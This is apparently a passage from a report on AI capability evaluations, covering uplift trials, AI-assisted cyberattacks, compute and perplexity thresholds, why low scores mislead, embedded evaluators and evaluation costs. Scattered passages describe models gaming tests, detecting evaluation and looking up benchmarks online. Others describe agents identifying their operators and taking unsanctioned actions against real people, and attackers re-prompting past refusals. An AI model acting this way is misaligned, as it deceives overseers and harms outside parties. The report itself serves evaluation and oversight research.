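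The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 27% and 12%.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The AI group did slightly better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that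 AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the organisers monitored.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer-based work, had very different results. Novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of them, with backgrounds in fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks with or without AI, usually one task each. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI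 also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

The written part of the study had only ten participants, and everyone in the study necessarily knew whether they were using AI. But those weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large. The models often did better on their own than the novices they were assisting, so the novices were not making full use of the models' capabilities.

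Question-based tests had suggested that models would help novices a great deal. Zhang and colleagues cite a result in which the leading reasoning model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly by their scores on the same test. The tests were therefore a good guide to what novices could achieve on a computer, but not to what they could finish in a laboratory.

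Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents, and participants who used them requested the right materials no more often than those who did not. The second is that participants used the models badly. Forty per cent never uploaded an image. However, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which is some evidence against this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

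The trial showed that expert-level answers don't turn a novice into an expert in eight weeks, so anyone who inferred from test scores alone that they would was overestimating the risk. AI may still give beginners dangerous help in biology, because the trial tested models from mid-2025 and could not rule out a doubling of success. It also did not cover people with some training, who can tell a good suggestion from a bad one. Real attackers, however, would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the organisers supplied to participants.

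### Trials in hacking

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a similar cybersecurity trial from the research organisation RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three practice attacks, each a chain of steps from first access to final goal. Half of the participants could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

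Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. The novices' gains came mainly at the first steps. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or confidence to start.

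Safeguards slowed some of the people with AI. Models refused at least one query from half of them, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, however, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use biological information despite the safeguards. The formula's third row, which assumes that safeguards prevent the model from helping with most attempts, is therefore optimistic for the models of 2025.

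A few months later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result on the same challenges. People had been given eight hours and a chatbot. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available to the public in April 2026, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

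Both the models and the way of using them had changed, and the retest can't separate the two effects. In at least one case an agent also built on progress that a different model had left behind on the target, so the times may slightly overstate its ability. Even so, the retest points to a serious limitation of uplift trials, which measure a person and a model together. If the person is what limits performance, the result can become obsolete as soon as the model no longer needs the person. The low uplift in 2025 accurately described what novices could do with a chatbot, but it was no basis for expecting them to remain harmless.

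Evidence on which attackers benefit most is limited and mixed. The RAND trial offers weak evidence that novices gain more. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day hacking contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot, while less skilled teams did worse. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed in other ways. If skilled groups do gain more, a trial that includes only novices will miss much of the added risk.

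### Turning scores into estimates of risk

Some researchers have tried to quantify the link between benchmark scores and risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that no existing cybersecurity benchmark maps its scores to concrete threats. A developer might learn that its model solves 40% of a set of challenges, but not whether the model could run a ransomware attack on its own. The paper proposes breaking an attack into steps, finding the bottleneck, and asking experts how much a model with a given score would raise the chance of getting past it.

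An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of step matters. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an attacker without AI has a 50%, 50%, 20% and 20% chance of completing them. The chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1%. A model that raises the third probability from 20% to 60% triples the overall chance to 3%. A model that makes the first step certain only doubles it to 2%, though a perfect score on that step might look more impressive in a report.

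*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with a baseline without AI for each scenario, such as a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, and then assigns a benchmark to each factor in the scenario. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, stands in for factors that involve cryptography or the creative use of tools. BountyBench, built from 40 real vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find, stands in for breaking into working systems. The researchers rank each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and use the hardest task a model solves as the measure of its ability. Experts then translate that measure into a probability.

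The result is a number that people can criticise, which is better than an unexplained judgement that a score is "concerning". But the number depends mostly on the experts' estimates. If each of four estimated probabilities is 1.5 times too high, the product is about five times too high. The March 2025 paper defends expert judgement by noting that US nuclear regulators use it to estimate the risks of power plants. The comparison is limited because attackers, unlike power plants, look for the weakest point in a safety case.

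Measuring a model's overall ability by the hardest task it solves assumes that it can also solve easier ones, but models often fail at these. The December 2025 estimates assume that attackers have full access to the model's dangerous abilities. This is reasonable for a model that anyone can download, but for one protected by filters and account checks, the estimates give an upper limit on the risk instead of a forecast.

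Koessler and colleagues called risk estimates immature in 2024, and these efforts don't overturn that view. They are useful mainly for choosing what to test, since a risk model shows which abilities would most affect the risk if an AI model acquired them.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The predictions can now be checked against later events. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI could transform hacking within months. By late September, Martin reported, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. That rise had come by 24 November, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, with victims in several sectors.

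Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI model through the stages of an attack. Security staff originally built these programs to test their own organisations' defences. Attackers combine them with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The consequences have ranged from outages to compromised systems.

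The attacks exploited no new weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as saying that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", but the NCSC also credits the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". The two statements are consistent if the first is about which attacks are possible and the second about how many one attacker can carry out in a day. The frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. This resembles the case in the last row of the table, where harm rises because attempts are cheap.

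Johnson describes an attack in which the intruder chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and simply asked the model to find a way in. The agent found and exploited a well-known type of database flaw within 90 minutes. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI, said the models involved were older and had safeguards that are easy to overcome. If a model refused, the attacker could open a new session and try again.

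These attacks did not require the newest models, which is a problem for anyone who uses tests of the newest model as the main measure of danger. The models the criminals used would have scored low on a test of whether a model can do something unprecedented.

Capability evaluations did give some useful warning, however. In June, Sperisen and colleagues had concluded from their retest that unskilled novices could probably exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". They were roughly right about the timing, and they had tested ordinary attacks with public models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes a study that found the open model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models in offensive hacking. On that estimate, evaluations of closed models give about half a year's notice of the capabilities criminals will be able to download and use without the developer's access limits.

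Nobody could have predicted the size of the rise in AI-assisted attacks from the evaluation scores. The NCSC says that ordinary good practice, such as patching known flaws, would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen, so the damage depends heavily on how many organisations neglect it. The attacks are also noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that stealthier attack frameworks may come. Some of the apparent increase may reflect better detection, since AI-assisted attacks are easier to recognise than they were a year ago.

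The harm a model can do depends on the state of defences as well as on its ability. A senior NCSC official argued in September that AI would favour attackers for now, because automated defences were not mature enough to rely on. In the longer run, repeated attacks may force organisations to fix old weaknesses, which would make a model with the same test score less dangerous. Heim and Koessler anticipated this in 2024, when they doubted that regulators should keep the permitted level of capability constant.

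### Training compute and perplexity as alternatives

Like capability scores, training compute and perplexity do not account for attackers, safeguards or defences. They can therefore track risk better than capability scores only if they track ability better, and recent evidence suggests that neither does.

Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Outside estimates had generally been too high. A reporting threshold of 10^26, such as the one in the revoked US executive order, would not have covered these models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 may well have covered them, depending on how far below 10^26 they were. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource"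 for AI research. Compute may be a better measure of a company's capacity for discovery than of a particular model's capability.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes some of the ways a model can become more capable with little increase in its counted training compute. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length, scored 77%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o by adding less than 10% to its training compute. Developers also train small models to imitate large ones, and the usual count for a small model leaves out the compute used for the large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it imitated, with 3% of the training compute.

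Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools built for a single biological task, such as predicting protein structures, generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do. A threshold low enough to include these tools would cover many harmless projects too.

Compute may still serve as an initial filter, since Epoch AI expects new abilities to keep appearing first in the models with the largest compute budgets. But a compute threshold is failing if frontier models fall below it, and regulators who keep such a threshold will have to lower it or add a second test.

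OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on loss or perplexity (how well a model predicts text) and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in monitoring their models' behaviour. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures loss on internal computer code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to resolve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. In perplexity, that is a fall from roughly 2.7 to 2.1. This small difference separates a chatbot that struggled with school mathematics from a system that does original research, and a regulator could not tell from the numbers alone where between them the danger begins.

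Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better guide than compute alone, because it reflects efficiency gains as well as the size of the training run. Perplexity is also continuous, which makes it easier to forecast than a collection of separate tests.

GPT-4o and o1 also illustrate Kaplan's objection that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief, using Kaplan's figures, reports that the two models have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but that GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. Neither compute nor loss differs much between the two models, although they are clearly not equally capable.

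Kaplan also objects that each company measures loss on its own code, so a limit of 0.76 would not mean the same thing at Anthropic as at OpenAI. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". That shift could make loss a worse guide to risk, because companies would be working hardest on the kind of training it doesn't measure.

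In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index have risen 52% as fast as scores at the open-model frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to look for gains in ways that don't depend on perplexity.

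A single overall score would be a weak guide to particular dangers even if it measured general ability perfectly. For example, it could not have shown that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity but not in biology.

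## Why a low score can be wrong, and who can check it

A model can also be more capable than its score suggests. Underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a developer who trusts a low score may release the model with too few safeguards. Failing a test is weaker evidence than passing it, and the more often the test misses an ability the model has, the weaker that evidence is.

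Suppose that before a test, evaluators think a model is equally likely to have or lack the ability to carry out some attack. If it lacks the ability, it will fail. If it has the ability, there is still a 40% chance that the test will miss it because the setup is poor. A pass would therefore show that the model has the ability. After a fail, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or 29%. If the evaluators improve the test until it misses the ability only 5% of the time, that chance falls to about 5%.

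Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023, includes a capability threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it added that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

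### How much a run of failures can rule out

Chance alone can hide an ability, as the earlier example of 20 failures showed. To find the highest success rate p that is still plausible after n failed runs, evaluators set the probability of failing every time to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 30 runs, evaluators can rule out only success rates above 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The last column of the table shows what an attacker could do with a model whose success rate is at the limit.

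| Runs, all failed | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | more than 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

For about 30 runs or more, 3/n is a good approximation, so halving the limit takes twice as many runs. Adding runs is easy for short questions but hard for long tasks. GPT-6 Astra needed 29 hours for its first working attack on a web browser, and 300 runs of that length, one after another, would take almost a year.

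More runs reduce the error due to chance, but they don't correct a fault that every run shares. If a configuration error prevents the model from saving its work, it will fail all 300 runs. The formula will then put the upper limit on its success rate at 1%, but that limit holds only while the model can't save its work. Once someone fixes the error, the success rate might be 40%. A missing tool or a bad prompt causes the same kind of error.

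The limit also applies only to the task the evaluators chose. A model that fails 300 times against one piece of software may be able to break into another, and an attacker can look for an easier target. Spreading the 300 runs over 30 tasks gives a broader picture, but a model that fails all ten runs on one task could still plausibly have a success rate of up to 26% on that task.

### Weak elicitation

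In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It gave two examples, both well known by then: best-of-N, in which evaluators sample several answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason step by step before it answers.

Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and its staff had recorded the gaps in an internal report. Someone who saw only the scores would not have known about the gaps.

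The same review shows why such gaps occur. Anthropic had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline because its teams wanted to improve their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Outside testers have had less control over their deadlines. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time to evaluate o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, than it had for an earlier model. METR expected that more elicitation effort would have produced higher scores.

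Practice has improved since then. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had begun to track elicitation gaps systematically. By autumn 2026 OpenAI was removing refusals and varying reasoning effort, but it still called its results a lower bound on ability. A lower bound can't show that a model is safe unless evaluators also have some idea of how much ability they have missed.

One way to estimate how much of a model's ability a team has missed is to have a second team work on the same test independently. If the second team raises the score from 40% to 42%, the first probably found most of that ability. If it raises the score to 60%, a third team might well find more.

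### Faults in the test itself

A model may answer a question correctly with one wording and fail with another. If it succeeds with one wording out of five, its average score across them is 20%, but an attacker can keep rephrasing until something works. Evaluators who want to rule out an ability could therefore count a question as solved if any wording succeeds. This method suits open-ended tasks with answers that are hard to guess, but not multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses at random among four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five tries.

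Contamination, the presence of test answers in a model's training data, usually makes scores too high, but it can also make a new model seem safer than it is by inflating the score of the older model it is compared with. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and can solve 40% of the other 70, so it scores 58%. Its successor can solve half of all the questions, but the developer has removed the leaked answers from its training data. The successor will score 50% and look weaker than the older model, although it is stronger.

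Evaluators can avoid this by writing new questions, as OpenAI did for its test of known browser flaws. They can also keep the questions secret, but then outsiders can't judge whether the questions are good.

Faulty scoring can lower a result without anyone noticing. If 10 of 50 tasks are impossible because the test software is broken, a perfect model scores 80%. An automatic grader can also lower the score by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. Cheating makes scoring harder too. METR noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its favour, according to TechCrunch. Evaluators who count such a run as a success may credit the model with a skill it lacks, but if they count it as a failure, they may miss that the model could have done the task without cheating.

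Some tests are harder than the real activity. Evaluators may impose a time limit, cut off the internet and forbid human help, whereas a criminal can work for weeks and step in when the model gets stuck. A model that can complete nine of the ten steps in an attack will score zero on a test that gives credit only for the whole attack, but a person who can do the remaining step would succeed with the model's help.

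A model that detects a test may behave differently. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra detected when it was being evaluated.

### How a developer could get a convenient result

All these faults can arise by accident, but a developer that wants a low score can also exploit them. This is the main reason Heim and Koessler rated capability evaluations low to medium on how hard they are to circumvent.

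The easiest way to get a misleadingly low score is to choose among tests. Suppose ten reasonable tests for an ability each have a 30% chance, independently, of placing a dangerous model below the threshold. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. A developer could run all ten and publish only a reassuring result. The published score would be accurate, but readers couldn't know about the other nine tests.

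The developer also decides how many tries to allow, when to stop improving the prompts and how to count refusals. On OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge, whether GPT-6 Astra passed the threshold depended only on how OpenAI counted refusals. OpenAI was free to choose either conclusion and drew the cautious one.

This freedom can bias the results even when everyone is honest. People tend to check a surprisingly high score for leaked answers and cheating, but they have little reason to look for a broken tool when they expected a low score. Developers can reduce the bias by committing to the tests, settings and thresholds in advance and publishing every result. They can also let someone else choose the tests.

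A 2026 case shows how much presentation matters near a threshold. It concerns the speed of research rather than a test of one model, but the temptation is the same. Anthropic's policy has a threshold that refers to AI doubling the rate of progress. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

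METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a reader of the public report could not have worked out.

### What an outsider needs

To check a score, an outsider needs the model that the developer tested. The public product is a poor substitute because it has filters and trained refusals. The outsider also needs the settings: the prompts, the tools, the amount of reasoning, the number of tries and the scoring rule. Without them, a different score might come from a different setup rather than a mistake.

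Transcripts, the full records of what the model did in each run, show why it failed. In a table of results, a zero caused by a crashed tool looks the same as a zero caused by lack of skill. Someone with the transcripts can find such faults and recalculate the score, but needs access to the model to test whether a better prompt would have worked.

Somebody must also understand the transcripts. A virologist can tell whether a laboratory plan would work, and a security researcher can tell whether an attack failed because of the model or the practice network. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need. Independence rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI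 platform Hugging Face, as saying that tests must also be repeatable.

Companies have granted some of this access before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR (2026) also reviewed the unredacted text of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed, among other things, how much Anthropic had redacted and whether its stated reasons were good.

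Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even full access to a finished model is not enough for outside evaluators. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, says many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. For example, an outsider with access only to the model can't find out whether the company monitors every copy of it.

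### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but belongs to an outside organisation. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies called for such arrangements. More than 100 researchers and other specialists soon signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what would make the arrangements credible. The letter says evaluators should control what they write, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose what access they had. It also asks each company to embed several organisations and let them disagree in public.

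Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like" access. EconoTimes reports that the team has six members, who have company equipment and a workspace. The team can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

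OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research has described its terms in some detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as has Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
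| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Limits on publication | No company veto | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about internal-only models |
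| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to explain the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can set its own priorities and run its own elicitation experiments within the agreed access, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire will study the internal workings of models and publish some of what it learns. But OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but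 it does little to help the public check OpenAI's results.

OpenAI's access terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz concludes that the pilots don't meet Altman's promise, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls them much more restrictive. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027.

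OpenAI's terms are otherwise good. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people above the company's management will see anything withheld from the public. It will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo's protection against redaction of unfavourable findings is also valuable, though OpenAI can still remove confidential evidence behind a finding.

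The OpenAI pilots will do little to confirm low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because they focus on whether models misbehave during training and internal use, and on whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. For biology and hacking, the main outside evidence still comes from organisations such as SecureBio and Irregular, which run their own tests. SecureBio also works with Anthropic as an evaluator.

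### The argument over redaction

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind the first large report from inside Anthropic, which appeared on 5 November. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent over eleven weeks at the company from August. They interviewed employees about fifteen times, studied internal data and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

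The public can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had taken place. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

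Anthropic defends redaction because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It described the redactions in METR's report as a way to keep confidential information from speeding up other AI developers. That reason is partly commercial, but it is also about safety if competitors would use the information to build dangerous models sooner. Redaction can also give evaluators deeper access, since a company would show them less if it expected everything to be published.

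The same reasoning supports some delay before publication. If an evaluator finds a way around a company's safeguards, publishing it before the company has repaired them would help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to allow time to fix problems before publishing.

Cotra (2026) makes the opposing case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She accepts that evaluators must leave some things out and that outsiders must trust them not to lie. But she argues that outsiders shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If the evidence is public, other scientists can draw their own conclusions, competing companies can copy safety methods that work, and everyone can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

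Much of the redacted evidence in METR's report from Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different estimate, so METR's honesty is not enough to settle the question.

Evaluators who depend on a company's permission are also in a weak position to object. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Halfway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

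Such heavy redaction isn't inevitable. In the exercise with four companies earlier in 2026, METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That exercise looked at whether AI agents inside the companies might misbehave. Discussing this probably involves fewer trade secrets than discussing the speed of research.

Even when secrecy is justified, someone other than the company and its chosen evaluator could examine the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes California's approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies have powers to verify their claims. A regulator with a legal right to information can criticise a company without risking that access.

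## What capability evaluations cost

Most published prices for capability evaluations cover only the computing needed to run the model, which is often a small part of the total cost. Evaluators also have to design the tasks, pay experts, build an environment that the model can't hack its way out of, and study what the model did. The developer may also lose revenue while it waits for the results.

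Some of these costs arise once for each test, and others recur with every model.

| Part of the cost | Once for each test | Again for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Designing tasks | Writing and checking the tasks and the scoring | Nothing, until the test becomes too easy or its answers leak |
| Experts | Measuring how well people do, known as a human baseline | Uplift trials and open-ended probing |
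| Running the model | Trial runs to check that the test works | Every attempt at every task |
| Secure environment | Building it | Upkeep, and stronger isolation for stronger models |
| Transcripts | Writing software to search them | Reading them and following up anything odd |
| Delay | Nothing | Any time the release waits for results |

### People, security and delay

People can cost much more than computing in an evaluation, as with RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research engineering tasks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, estimates that the chips for one pass through all seven tasks cost between $140 and $840. The human baseline took 71 attempts by experts, each lasting up to eight hours, which would cost up to $57,000 at an assumed wage of $100 an hour. However, METR can compare every later model with the same human scores.

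Uplift trials are harder to reuse, because they measure people working with particular models. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran for eight weeks with 153 participants. If they worked 20 hours a week for $25 an hour, their pay would be about $612,000, before any spending on laboratory space, materials or staff. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many participants, which would raise the pay to more than $2.4 million.

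Reading transcripts also takes a lot of expert time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) produces thousands of them in its automated tests. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts, many of which would fill dozens of pages. If the average were 20 pages and a reader needed two minutes a page, reading them all would take about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

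Evaluators can use AI models to search the transcripts for suspicious parts, then read only those parts themselves. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which tested nine models on nine benchmarks, used this method and found that some agents had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task.

A secure environment is partly a one-off expense, but it has to meet a higher standard as models get stronger. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which an agent inside its test environment named the organisation and identified one of the human operators, despite countermeasures. Later in the year, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened security and says more work remains.

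Delaying a release could cost more than everything else involved in evaluating a model. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $20 million a week. Holding it back for two weeks to finish the tests would postpone $40 million of revenue, and the developer might never recover some of it if customers went to a competitor. Acting on safety concerns also takes time. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its infrastructure security, and held back larger training runs for longer.

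### A cheap run on an expensive test

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network on which models practise attacks. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security company SpecterOps worked on it with AISI, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost only $168 in model usage and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

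The $168 covers one more attempt on an existing network and excludes the work of building it. This network was probably harder to build than AISI's earlier ranges. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new range has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Its builders therefore had to defend the whole network properly, whereas before they could leave a weak path for the model to find.

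These figures leave out AISI's staff costs for the range. An example with invented numbers shows how those costs would affect the price per model. If six people worked on the range for five months at $15,000 a month each, building it would cost $450,000. Twelve runs per model at $168 each would add about $2,000. If evaluators used the range for 20 models, the average cost would be $24,500 per model. If it became too easy after two models, the average would be $227,000.

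The low price of a run is also evidence about risk, because an attacker with the same model and no safeguards to get around would pay about as much per attempt as AISI did. The attacker also would not have to build the network.

Failed runs can cost more than successful ones, because a model that succeeds can stop early, while a stuck one may continue until its budget runs out. Ruling out a success rate above 1% on a single task takes roughly 300 failed runs, which would cost about $129,000 if each cost $429.

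### The price of running agent benchmarks

The largest public accounts of running costs come from ordinary agent benchmarks, which test work such as programming and web browsing. These benchmarks aren't designed to detect dangerous abilities, but their costs have the same structure as those of evaluations that are. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, which is less than $2 per run and about $4,400 per model.

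The cost of an evaluation varies greatly with the model and its scaffolding. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that a single software task could cost from $0.08 to $32. In the table, the figures for the first three benchmarks come from that paper, and those for the last two are estimates from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Price of one pass |
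|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Deals with 50 customer service requests | Median $22, maximum $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified, short version | Fixes 50 faults in software | Median $163, maximum $1,600 |
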